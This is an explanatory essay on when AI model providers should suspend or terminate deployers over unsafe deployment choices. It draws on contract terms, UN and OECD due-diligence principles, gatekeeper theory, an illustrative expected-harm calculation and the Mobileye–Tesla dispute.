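# When upstream AI providers should cut off deployers over unsafe deployment choices

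## What an upstream AI provider can see, require and switch off

Upstream providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large AI models and sell access to them. Many of their customers are deployers, companies that build the model into their own products, such as a customer-service chat window, a program that reviews contracts or a talking toy. The deployer decides what the product is for, who may use it and which safeguards it has. Some deployers choose badly, for example by skipping the age check or turning off a filter because paying customers complain about it. The provider can then keep selling, press for changes, or cut the deployer off by ending its access to the model. Makers of car components, drugs and computer chips have faced the same decision about their customers.

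How much a provider can achieve this way depends on its connection to the deployer, the records that connection leaves and the terms of their contract.

### From the model to the user

The deployer usually never receives a copy of the model, which runs in a data center. Instead, the provider issues the deployer a key, a long password that lets the deployer's software send requests over the API (application programming interface), the connection through which one program calls on another. A request contains the user's latest message, usually the earlier conversation, and the system prompt, which is the deployer's standing instructions to the model on what role to play and what to avoid. The answer returns over the same connection, and the deployer decides whether its software displays, rewrites or blocks it.

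Deployers often get a model through another company rather than directly from its developer. Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud companies resell other firms' models, so a deployer may have an account with the cloud company and none with the developer. The developer's rules still apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who reach its model, Claude, through a cloud provider or authorized reseller, as well as people who use products built on it. Databricks, a data company that offers OpenAI models, posts OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its own documentation. Users of a product may not know whose model it runs on. Anthropic requires makers of consumer chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, but not that it uses Claude.

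Take a small company that wants to sell a story and homework app for children aged eight to twelve. Its choice of supplier already settles something, since under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) no developer may use that API for an app that under-18s are likely to use. OpenAI and Anthropic do allow products for minors, on conditions. Say the company picks OpenAI. It opens an account, enters a payment card, receives a key and writes a system prompt asking for a patient tutor who keeps to schoolwork and stories. A ten-year-old types a question, the app sends it off together with the system prompt, and an answer comes back a few seconds later. Before that can happen safely, somebody has to make at least these choices:

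| Safety choice | Who makes it | Can the provider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the model refuses because of its training | Provider | Yes |
| Classifiers (programs that sort text) scanning traffic for abuse | Provider | Yes |
| Which models the account may use, and how heavily | Provider | Yes |
| The system prompt | Deployer | Yes, where it may read the traffic |
| Adjustable safety settings on the API | Deployer, within the provider's limits | Yes |
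| Age check and parental consent | Deployer | No |
| A second filter on answers before the child reads them | Deployer | Only if it runs on the provider's own tools |
| Whether an adult reads alerts, and how soon | Deployer | No |
| How the company advertises the app, and to whom | Deployer | Only by looking, as anyone could |

The deployer's rows make up the app's safety configuration, meaning the safeguards that the deployer switches on, switches off or leaves out. Providers offer tools to help with this. OpenAI, for example, gives developers moderation tools, and in 2026 it added ready-written teen safety policies for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that helps developers build classifiers, according to *OpenAI's New Teen Safety Policies & gpt-oss-safeguard* (2026). The deployer has to add these tools to the app, and may not do so if rushed.

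### What the logs show and what they miss

Google describes the data it keeps in unusual detail. It logs paying Gemini API customers' prompts (including system prompts) and the responses for a limited period, to detect violations and meet legal demands. It also keeps account settings, billing history, the length of each request, technical identifiers such as IP addresses, and a record of when its safety filters were triggered.

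A provider with such records could tell from the system prompt that the homework app is for children, and could detect a run of conversations about self-harm. But the records leave out much of what matters. They include the child's age only if the child mentions it or the app passes it on. Requests normally arrive from the deployer's server, so the IP address belongs to the company and not to the family. The deployer's own filter runs after the answer has left the provider's systems, so if the log contains a frightening answer about knives, the provider can't tell from the log whether the app blocked it or the child read it.

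A deployer knows more about its product than the provider can see, and reading the logs more carefully does not close that gap. The provider can download and try a public app, but it cannot do the same with a hospital's internal tool or a government system.

Providers have no logs to review for some traffic. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store prompts, and some other arrangements have nearly the same effect. According to *Abuse monitoring* (2025), part of the documentation for Google's cloud platform Vertex AI, Google logs prompts for abuse monitoring only from customers who do not pay by invoice, and those customers can apply for an exemption. Google keeps these logs for up to 30 days. Invoiced accounts tend to belong to larger businesses, so the deployers with the most users may well be the ones whose prompts Google does not keep. Automated filters can still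 run on unlogged traffic, but nobody can later read the prompts that triggered them. When a cloud company resells a developer's model, requests usually run through the cloud company's systems, so the developer may also learn little beyond total usage.

The provider can also ask customers for information. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests, including requests to verify how they use the model. The May 2025 edition of OpenAI's Services Agreement has no comparable clause, though OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* gives customers a limited right to audit OpenAI.

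OpenAI used to know more about its customers' products. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that until October 2022 developers had to apply and wait for approval. The next month OpenAI also replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Since November 20, 2026 it has required prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. Ordinary apps that use a model to power their features don't need approval.

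### Safeguards the providers require

All three companies set conditions on high-stakes uses. OpenAI forbids customers to automate consequential actions in fields such as credit, housing, medicine and employment without human review. In eleven high-risk areas, Anthropic requires that a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation review it before anyone relies on it, and that the person affected be told AI was involved. Anthropic also requires that, where the model controls equipment that could hurt someone, a qualified person be able to stop it at any moment, and that the machine or a separate controller enforce limits such as those on speed, force or dose.

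Anthropic's rule used to be narrower. Its *Usage policy update* of August 2025 limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists the current version in *Anthropic API Usage Policy* with an effective date of November 12, 2026. That version applies to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation, so it covers an employer screening job applicants.

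Google prohibits more uses from the start. Developers may not use the Gemini API in clinical practice or to give medical advice. For permitted uses, developers choose the safety settings, though an app with looser settings may need Google's review and approval.

For the children's app, OpenAI's rules prohibit graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content for minors, sexual or violent roleplay with them, and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. Its 2025 Services Agreement also requires a parent's or guardian's consent. Anthropic would hold the same app to a separate set of guidelines for products serving minors, plus all applicable law. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI with academic research in mind and found that they varied substantially in strictness, so a deployer who dislikes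 one provider's conditions can look for another provider.

The most concrete list of deployer safeguards is in OpenAI's contract for US federal agencies, approved on April 30, 2026. A customer that builds on the version of the API accredited for government use must limit any chat application to set topics or trusted documents, which rules out general-purpose chatbots. It must also require outside users to log in, run moderation software, and tell OpenAI if it notices a spike in severe abuse. This reporting duty obliges the deployer to pass on facts that OpenAI might never see for itself. For most of the other rules, OpenAI has to take the deployer's word that it complies. For example, API traffic doesn't show whether a doctor read and corrected a model's diagnosis.

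### When the contract allows a cut-off

A suspension is a cut-off that the provider says it will lift if conditions are met. Anthropic may suspend all or part of its service if it "reasonably believes or determines" that a customer or one of the customer's users is breaking the usage policy. It does not have to prove the breach first. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice but sets no minimum notice period, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

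The same clause lets Anthropic suspend a customer for using Claude to build a competing product, or because supplying that customer would become materially more expensive. Since the clause covers both safety and commercial grounds, it can be hard for outsiders to tell which one led to a suspension, and the clause contains nothing that would expose a safety reason used as a pretext. Anthropic can end the contract without any reason by giving 30 days' notice. If it alleges a material breach, the customer has 30 days to fix it.

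OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed suspension where the law required it, where the customer broke the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or where OpenAI had to act to prevent or stop a "Security Emergency". The agreement defined that term broadly, to cover any use that could reasonably lead to a credible risk of harm, or to legal liability for OpenAI or anyone else. OpenAI agreed to try to give notice first, but could skip it where reasonably necessary. Termination was harder than at Anthropic. Unless the customer became insolvent or closed, it required a material breach that the customer failed to cure within 30 days of written notice. The current edition dates from January 1, 2026, and a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* lists much the same three grounds for suspension.

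A customer with enough bargaining power can narrow these rights. In its contract with OpenAI, the federal government has protections that the maker of the homework app lacks. OpenAI keeps its emergency power, but to suspend the government for breaking OpenAI's policies, it has to go through the government's contract-disputes procedure, and it must keep performing the contract while a dispute is pending.

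An app maker can appeal a cut-off. OpenAI invites customers to contest enforcement decisions they think are mistaken. Anthropic's contract provides for 45 days of informal talks and then arbitration, although either side may ask a court for an order sooner. That is a long wait for a business that has lost its service. In April 2026, a company with more than 60 Claude accounts lost them all without explanation and found that it could appeal only through a web form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. Anthropic restored the accounts, and the cause was apparently a false positive, probably from an automated system. This was one complaint posted on social media, so it isn't evidence of how often mistaken cut-offs happen. Only employees lost access in this case, but if the company had run a public app on the model, its users would have lost access too.

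### Responses short of termination

Asking the deployer a question is the mildest response, and often the most useful, because the deployer knows things about the deployment that the provider can't see. Google's staff may ask a Vertex AI customer to clarify flagged prompts before they do anything else. With the homework app, one email could establish whether a filter blocks the frightening answer before it reaches the child.

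If the reply is bad, or never comes, the provider can issue a warning with a deadline. The OpenAI and Anthropic contracts already contain 30-day cure periods that can serve as that deadline. A warning works best when it names the safeguard the provider wants, such as an age check or a moderation filter, and makes continued supply depend on it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) described roughly this sequence, in which OpenAI might first ask a developer to make changes, and repeated or serious violations could lead to suspension or termination. Contract terms can also give deployers a financial reason to keep safeguards in place, even without a warning. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer that disabled or ignored relevant safety features loses OpenAI's protection against copyright claims over the model's output.

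The next measure is a rate limit, which caps how many requests the account may send. This limits the number of people exposed and stops the product growing, but it doesn't make any individual conversation safer. The provider can also withhold new models, which puts pressure on a deployer that competes on quality while its existing users keep their service. Conditional access has a precedent, since Anthropic already makes customers apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. But withholding a new model can backfire if that model handles distressed children better, because punishing the company then leaves its users with the worse one.

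Suspension stops the product for everyone at once, unless the deployer has a second supplier ready. It also gives the provider the most leverage, meaning power to change what the deployer does by withholding supply, because the deployer is losing customers and can stop the loss by complying. Termination ends that leverage, since the provider no longer has a service to restore, and the provider can no longer see the deployer's traffic. The provider may still collect some of the revenue, because under the 2025 agreement any unpaid minimum commitment fell due immediately when OpenAI terminated.

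### Models that nobody can switch off

All of these responses depend on the model staying on computers that the provider or its reseller controls. A model consists of weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, and some developers publish them for anyone to download, as OpenAI has done with gpt-oss-safeguard. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. They need no key that the developer could revoke, and the developer receives no logs. The developer can attach conditions to the license and sue those who break them, if it can find them. It can also take down the download page and keep its next model private, but existing copies will still work.

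Even a private contract runs into this problem once the software is installed on a customer's own systems. OpenAI can require the customer to delete every copy of its licensed software on termination, but the clause includes no means of checking. A similar problem arises with distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI bans distillation for rival models partly because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, but closing a customer's account doesn't disable a model the customer has already trained.

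A deployer that has been cut off can also switch to an open-weight model. The homework app's maker could download one for free, connect it over a weekend and keep the same owl on the screen. The children would probably notice little. OpenAI's classifiers would no longer scan their conversations, and any replacement would be up to the company that had skipped the safeguards.

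## How to judge whether a cut-off would reduce harm

If the maker of the homework app can replace its model over a weekend, cutting it off could leave the children with a worse product. Keeping it as a customer is also a problem, because the provider would still earn money from an app it has reason to think is dangerous. A provider can decide using a United Nations standard, a legal theory of gatekeepers or a short calculation of expected harm, but these sometimes lead to different decisions.

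### The United Nations' answer

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are a voluntary standard for how companies should deal with harm to people. Microsoft says in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it has aligned its human rights program with them. The principles cover any business linked to a company's products or services, including customers, though people often apply them to clothing brands and the factories they buy from. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR B-Tech), addresses customers' use of technology and extends a company's responsibility to influencing its business partners.

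Under Principle 19, what a company should do depends on its part in the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes to harm done by another business, it should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. A company can also be linked to harm without contributing to it, for example when a customer does the harm with the company's product. Under the commentary, a company in that situation should first use the leverage it has. If that isn't enough, it should try to gain more, for example by offering help or incentives, or by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account credible assessments of the harm that leaving would do.

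The provider might first ask the homework app's deployer to add an age check and a second filter. It could then offer an engineer to help install them, or ask the cloud company that resells the model to make the same request. The UN's definition of leverage includes any ability to change the harmful practice, so offering help counts as leverage, just as threatening to withdraw does.

The commentary also makes an allowance for "crucial" relationships, where the other business supplies something essential that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. Even then, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether to leave. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can put it right. Model providers can rarely use this allowance, because a deployer pays for the model but supplies nothing the provider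 needs to run it. Even the largest account isn't crucial in this sense. A cloud company that resells the model and also runs it in its own data centers might qualify. A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show what it is doing about it, and should accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

The OECD (2026) adapted this approach to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. While the other party fixes the problem, a company may continue the relationship or suspend it. Ending the relationship is appropriate when attempts at a fix have failed, no fix is feasible, or the harm is too severe. The OECD also suggests using leverage by restricting services that a sold AI system needs to run, such as updates and servers, an option that suits model providers well. In concentrated AI markets, leaving may not be feasible. The law firm Freshfields notes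 that the OECD then encourages companies to report the situation internally, keep monitoring it and revisit the decision.

The difference between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters here. The OECD gives the example of a company that sells worker-monitoring software to a business with a record of unlawful union busting, which uses it to help decide whom to dismiss for organizing a union. The OECD considers that the seller contributed to the harm, because the software's intended use was likely to cause harm, the software lacked safeguards, and the customer's record increased the risk. But if a university gets the same software for a study and then monitors its own staff without their consent, the seller has not contributed, because it had no reason to foresee this. In another example, a company buys training data from a firm that mistreats its workers. The OECD warns that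 the buyer's link to the harm may become a contribution if it keeps buying and does nothing.

By this reasoning, the homework app's provider is at first only linked to the harm. Once it has read the answer about knives and confirmed that no filter blocks such answers, each month it keeps supplying the app without acting brings it closer to contributing to the harm.

Principle 19 puts the steps in a sensible order and requires a provider to consider the harm of leaving, but it doesn't specify how much harm would justify staying. A provider that follows it also leaves only after running out of leverage, when its departure is least likely to change what the deployer does and may end only its own involvement. The Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities, adds that a company should consider the effects on people whatever its reason for leaving. So a provider that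 drops the homework app for commercial reasons should still consider the children who use it.

### Kraakman's gatekeepers

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who could have prevented someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the standard examples. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces his four conditions:

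- The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties against the wrongdoer don't deter it.
- Gatekeepers lack sufficient private incentives to intervene.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. He wrote his conditions for lawmakers, but a provider can use them to examine its own position.

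Penalties work better against some deployers than others. A regulator can fine the maker of a children's app, but a small company may not be able to pay much, and the fine comes after children have used the app. A hospital or bank usually answers to a regulator that can inspect its records and knows far more than the model provider does, so the provider has less reason to step in unless the regulator is slow or absent.

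The condition about incentives is awkward to apply to model providers. Laidlaw (2010) observes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A model provider that charges by usage does benefit, because it is paid for an unsafe app's requests too. Fear of bad publicity gives it a reason to act, but how strong a reason is uncertain. Spier and Van Loo (2025) write in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that courts and legislatures largely exempted online platforms from liability partly because they speculated that market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors voluntarily. Spier and Van Loo point to devastating harms to privacy and health that bad actors have caused through those platforms. A provider judging its own case can use this condition to check whether revenue from the deployer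 could be making it too lenient, or a competing product too strict.

Some safeguards are harder to check than others. A provider can easily search its logs for violent answers, but it has to ask the deployer about an age check and then find a way to verify the reply. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn parties away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who know their clients well enough to monitor and influence them. A provider acts as a bouncer when it terminates an account, and as a chaperone when it suspends the account, sets conditions and checks that they are met. Chaperoning takes more staff time and needs the deployer's cooperation, and a provider with many thousands of customers can do it for only a few of them. Under the UN principles, a company with too many relationships to examine may concentrate on those where the risk is greatest.

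Reliability is the hardest condition to meet, as the case of the forum Kiwi Farms illustrates. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes how technology companies withdrew their services in 2022 from the forum, whose members organized harassment campaigns. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, dropped it on September 3, twelve days after a campaign against the forum began on Twitter. A Russian competitor that was still supporting the forum suspended its service two days later, and another protection company followed on September 15. Even some of the world's roughly 15 top-tier network operators blocked routes to it at times. The forum went down completely for about a week in September and again in October, but then came back.

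The suppliers failed by Kraakman's standard because they did not reliably stop the misconduct. But Vu and colleagues found that posts, active users and traffic all fell by about half. Harm may have fallen by less than activity did, because roughly 87% of casual users left but half of the core members stayed, and newcomers became more toxic during their first weeks. A lawmaker has good reason to require that suppliers can reliably stop misconduct before punishing those that fail to act. But a partial reduction may be enough for a provider deciding about one customer, so the provider needs to estimate how much harm would remain.

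### Calculating the harm that remains

After a cut-off, the deployer may switch to a substitute, repair the product and go on with it, or stop offering it. Expected harm is then:

**Harm after a cut-off = (chance of substitution × harm under the substitute) + (chance of repair × harm after repair)**

If the product stops, it does no harm, so that outcome adds nothing to the total. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose the app now does 100 units of harm. It would do 120 on a substitute without the provider's classifiers and 20 after a repair.

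| | Termination | Suspension with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of substitution | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of repair | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the product stops | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Substitution's share of expected harm | 0.6 × 120 = 72 | 0.2 × 120 = 24 |
| Repair's share of expected harm | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
| **Expected harm** | **78** | **38** |
| Reduction from 100 | 22 | 62 |

Suspension reduces harm more than termination does because the deployer can regain access by fixing the app, and a fix such as adding an age check may cost less than rebuilding on another model. A terminated deployer may still fix the app to satisfy its next provider. Suspension loses its advantage if the deployer doesn't believe the provider will restore its access.

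Termination can also backfire. If the chance that the product stops remains at 0.1, termination increases harm once the chance of substitution exceeds 0.82.

The harm under the substitute matters just as much, and research on online communities gives examples of both increases and decreases in harm after a ban. Vu and colleagues cite work showing that users banned from Twitter and Reddit became more toxic when they moved to Gab, a less regulated network. After Reddit banned its forum The_Donald, members who moved to their own website posted less but expressed more toxic and radical views. If the homework app's substitute did 50 units of harm instead of 120, termination would leave 36 units instead of 78. The provider should therefore try to find out whether the deployer would probably move to another company's guarded model or to an open-weight model with no safeguards added.

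If a quarter of the deployers that promise a repair change nothing, their products still do 100 units of harm, and suspension leaves 52 units of harm instead of 38. This is a reason to test the app before restoring access. The OECD likewise recommends extensive testing before anyone redeploys a suspended AI system, ideally with outsiders involved, and a high bar for systems that are known to be capable of harm.

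Cooperation among providers would make substitution harder. If other providers also refused an app without an age check, the chance of substitution after termination might fall to 0.3 and the chance of repair rise to 0.6. Expected harm would then be 48. The UN principles encourage such cooperation, but the OECD says it must comply with competition law, which limits the agreements rival sellers may make about their customers.

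### How sure the provider needs to be

The figures so far assume that the app is unsafe. The provider may be wrong about that, for instance if the deployer's own filter blocked the answer about knives. Let *p* be the probability that the product is unsafe, *B* the net gain from acting if it is, and *L* the loss from acting if it is safe. The expected gain is *p* × *B* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. Acting makes sense when the gain is larger, which means when:

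***p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)**

The loss includes the children losing their tutor and the company losing income. Suppose this loss, *L*, is 30. Termination has a *B* of 22, so the provider should terminate only if *p*, the probability that the app is unsafe, is above 30/52, or about 0.58. Suspension has a *B* of 62, which lowers the threshold to 30/92, or about 0.33. A provider that thinks the app is equally likely to be safe or unsafe should therefore suspend it but not terminate it.

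The loss *L* is probably smaller for a suspension than for termination, because the provider can reverse a mistake. If quick reinstatement cut the loss to 10, the threshold for suspension would be about 0.14. But a long suspension could do as much damage as termination, particularly to a small company with one product.

If an unsafe product also does some good, the provider should subtract the loss of that good from *B*. Suppose the app gives a few children dangerous answers but helps many others learn to read, and termination would take away 15 units of that benefit. *B* falls from 22 to 7, and the threshold for termination rises to about 0.81. This subtraction accounts for the harm of leaving, which the UN principles require companies to consider, and for the losses to innocent third parties that Kraakman describes.

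More severe harms, by contrast, lower the threshold for termination. If every harm in the table were ten times as large and *L* stayed at 30, the threshold would drop to 0.12. A provider can therefore act on weaker evidence against a product that might help someone build a weapon than against one that gives children bad advice about homework.

The deployer's answer to a question about the filter could raise or lower *p* substantially, so it makes sense to wait for the answer unless serious harm could happen in the meantime.

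The 0.6 chance of substitution is a guess. The calculation is useful because it shows which guesses the decision depends on, but a provider can choose guesses that suit it. It could persuade itself that *p* is high if it sells a rival app, or low if it depends on the deployer's fees. Staff with no stake in the account should make the estimates. For difficult cases, the UN commentary recommends independent expert advice.

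### Complicity, deterrence and legitimacy

Some people would refuse to supply an unsafe product even if a rival would supply it the next day, because they object to taking part in the harm. The UN commentary gives this objection some support. According to the commentary, people may see a company as complicit, in the everyday sense, if it benefits from another party's abuse. In international criminal law, aiding and abetting generally means knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on a crime. Neither description has an exception for cases where someone else would have given the same help. Under Principle 19, too, a company that contributes to harm should stop contributing. The commentary discusses the harm that ending a relationship could cause only for companies that are linked to the original harm without contributing to it.

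A provider that withdraws to avoid complicity may leave other people worse off. If the substitute is worse, the provider's withdrawal raises the harm to the children from 100 to 120. But every supplier in the market can say that someone else would do it, and if they all rely on that excuse, none will withdraw. The complicity argument is most convincing when the provider knows of grave harm and has already failed to get it fixed. When the deployer might still agree to an age check, the argument is a better reason to set a deadline than to leave. Suspension often meets both concerns, because the provider stops taking part at once and the deployer still has a reason to repair the app. A supplier that is legally required to stop has to do so regardless of these arguments.

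Deterrence could also justify a cut-off that increases the harm from the customer being cut off. Suppose the deployer is certain to switch to the worse substitute, so cutting it off adds 20 units of harm. If the news persuaded one other deployer to reduce its harm from 100 units to 20, the cut-off would prevent more harm than it caused. Other deployers would have to hear about the cut-off, learn which safeguard was missing and expect the provider to catch them too.

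The harassment forum Kiwi Farms is a discouraging precedent for deterrence. Cloudflare was among the companies that dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017, and the extremist forum 8chan lost suppliers in 2019, yet Kiwi Farms continued to grow under Cloudflare's protection until 2022. Such a forum may be unusually hard to deter, and a business with investors and paying customers has more to lose. But strict enforcement could also lead businesses to hide their conduct, by seeking contracts under which the provider stores no prompts, or to keep a second supplier ready. Deterrence can strengthen an already close case for a cut-off, but it is a poor reason to cut off a deployer that doesn't deserve it, because the provider would be punishing one company to frighten others.

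Cut-offs also raise the question of who gave providers the right to police their customers. Laidlaw, drawing on the legal scholar Jody Freeman, notes that private gatekeepers are not bound by the norms of professionalism and public service that apply to public institutions. She also criticizes accounts like Kraakman's for treating the people subject to gatekeeping as sources of misconduct and neglecting their rights. Vu and colleagues raise a related concern that the companies that acted against Kiwi Farms did so without a court order and gave in to public pressure, although technology firms had previously resisted substantial pressure from governments.

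Providers can defend a cut-off by saying that the deployer agreed to their terms and that declining to sell is not the same as regulating. This is a good defense when the deployer has several other suppliers. As the provider's leverage grows, a cut-off becomes more likely to work but harder to defend as an ordinary business decision, because a provider without real competitors decides whether the deployer can operate at all.

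Governments already require some large companies to police others, as Van Loo (2021) describes in *The New Gatekeepers*. Facebook has to check how app developers protect privacy, Citibank has to look for deceptive selling at call centers, and Exxon has to examine the environmental standards of offshore oil platforms. These examples show that a private company can do this job legitimately, but not that it may assign the job to itself, since a provider enforcing its own usage policy has no such mandate. Leaving everything to the state has drawbacks too. Vu and colleagues conclude that even a series of court orders against a dispersed community's service providers would probably achieve little unless the authorities could also stop the people who maintain its site.

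Without a mandate, a provider's legitimacy depends largely on how it acts. It has a strong case for a cut-off if it enforces a rule it published in advance to protect people from serious harm, gives its reasons and hears an appeal. OpenAI could defend suspending a children's app that skipped the parental consent its contract requires. It would have a much weaker case for cutting off a lawful chatbot because its executives disliked the chatbot's politics.

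## Mobileye and Tesla, and Volvo and Uber

Carmakers buy much of their safety technology from other companies and then decide how it works in the finished car. Tesla was a deployer when it built Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, around a chip from the Israeli company Mobileye. In 2016 Mobileye cut off supply for Tesla's future cars, citing safety, while Tesla blamed a commercial dispute. Volvo, by contrast, let Uber switch off the emergency braking in Volvo test cars and kept working with Uber after one of the cars killed a pedestrian.

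### Mobileye's chip and Tesla's settings

Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip analyzed camera images to detect vehicles and lane markings. Korosec (2016), in *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech*, describes it as a critical component of Autopilot, which also used radar, ultrasonic sensors and GPS. Autopilot could steer a Tesla within its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, but the driver still had to watch the road. According to Consumer Reports, Mobileye said in July 2016 that it had not designed its then-current emergency braking for vehicles crossing the car's path, and that it expected to detect them from 2018.

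Tesla chose the safeguards that were supposed to keep drivers attentive. In its owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, which cars enter and leave by ramps. The software was far more permissive, according to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Autopilot checked for the driver's hands by measuring force on the steering wheel. Above 45 mph, it waited one to five minutes before its first warning. At lower speeds, it gave no warning except on certain curves. Autopilot also ran on roads that the manual excluded.

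### How the partnership ended

Mobileye says it first warned Tesla about hands-free driving in May 2015, a year before anyone died. Its press release, reproduced in Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016), says the warnings came in communications between its chairman, Amnon Shashua, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. According to Mobileye, Musk confirmed after a meeting in person that drivers would need their hands on the wheel to activate Autopilot. Tesla launched Autopilot in late 2015 with hands-free activation.

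Drivers soon posted videos of themselves with their hands off the wheel. Musk worried publicly about people doing "crazy things", and in January 2016 Tesla said it was modifying the system.

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in his Model S near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the highway. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath it, which sheared off the roof and killed him. Neither Brown nor the car had braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time it had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It had shown him seven visual warnings, and each time he touched the wheel soon enough to keep the system running.

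Tesla disclosed the crash in late June. In early July, Musk tweeted his thanks to Mobileye and to Bosch, which made the radar, for helping to improve Autopilot. On July 26, Mobileye announced that its work with Tesla would end with the EyeQ3. It said it would keep supporting the existing Autopilot and promised a significant upgrade to crash avoidance and automatic steering. Shashua spoke of Mobileye's reputation and the need for a very high level of safety, but he did not mention the crash, and Mobileye would not say which company had ended the deal. Musk replied that Tesla had expected the split and that it would have no material effect on Tesla's plans. He said that having to support hundreds of models from older carmakers slowed Mobileye's engineering.

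Shashua was blunter on September 14 in a Reuters interview, which Fortune published as *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). He said Mobileye had broken with Tesla because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". He objected that Tesla boasted about what Autopilot could do while cautioning drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla replied that it had never called Autopilot a self-driving system and had continuously educated customers about their responsibilities.

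The next day Tesla accused Mobileye of using safety as a pretext. In Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016), a Tesla spokeswoman said that Mobileye had learned that Tesla would use its own vision system in upcoming versions of Autopilot. She said Mobileye then tried to force Tesla to drop that system, pay Mobileye more and use Mobileye's products in future hardware. When Tesla refused, she said, Mobileye ended support for future cars and put out statements implying that safety was the reason. Mobileye responded on September 16 with the press release about its warnings to Musk.

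### Safety reason or pretext

The public record supports part of Mobileye's account. Tesla launched Autopilot with hands-free driving, and data from Brown's car show how long a driver could go without touching the wheel. The earlier warnings are harder to confirm because the evidence for them is Mobileye's own description of private conversations.

Mobileye's conduct after the launch fits its account less well. It kept supplying the chip for more than half a year after Tesla broke the promise that Mobileye says Musk had made. When it left, it withdrew only from future cars, although the hands-free Teslas it objected to were already on the road. Mobileye had a good reason to keep supporting those cars, since their drivers would have been worse off without the upgrade. But it also waited until September to say plainly that it had left over safety.

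Some evidence for Tesla's account predates the public quarrel. In July an unnamed source at Tesla told Fortune that the company planned to replace Mobileye's technology with its own camera software, so Tesla did not invent the rival project in September to explain the break. Mobileye acknowledged knowing that Tesla had a small team working on one, but said it knew little more. Electrek points out that Mobileye never addressed the most serious allegation in its press release, that it had threatened to withhold chips unless Tesla committed to its future products. Mobileye wrote that it left "failing agreement on necessary changes in the relationship". Those changes could have been safety limits, better commercial terms or both.

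Nobody has produced a document or a figure showing that Mobileye demanded more money. The only price quoted at the time came from George Hotz, a hacker who had started a self-driving company, Comma.ai. He told Fortune he would be happy to license technology to Musk "for double" if Tesla's in-house work went badly, but this was a joke from a competitor of Mobileye and isn't evidence of what Mobileye charged. Tesla had also given a different reason for the split in July, when it said that Mobileye couldn't keep up with Tesla's product changes.

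Mobileye's finances don't settle the matter either. The company supplied 27 carmakers, which represented around 70% of the market, and Shashua said that Tesla made up an immaterial share of its revenue. Mobileye could therefore afford to lose Tesla, whether by leaving on principle or by making demands that Tesla might refuse. Shashua also gave a partly commercial reason, saying it would hurt Mobileye and the whole industry if a company of its reputation remained associated with Tesla's approach.

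One test for pretext is how the supplier treats other customers that do the same thing. Audi and BMW sold models that, like Tesla's, judged a driver's attention by force on the steering wheel, and Mobileye kept both as customers. So the method alone can't explain the break with Tesla. Mobileye's objection makes more sense if it was about how long Tesla let drivers ignore the wheel and how Tesla advertised the system. Mobileye probably had real safety concerns and also wanted to keep Tesla from replacing it. Some customers of AI companies also compete with them, as the coding tools Windsurf and Cursor do, and when an AI company withholds a model from such a customer, outsiders will have the same trouble separating its motives.

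### Whether any car became safer

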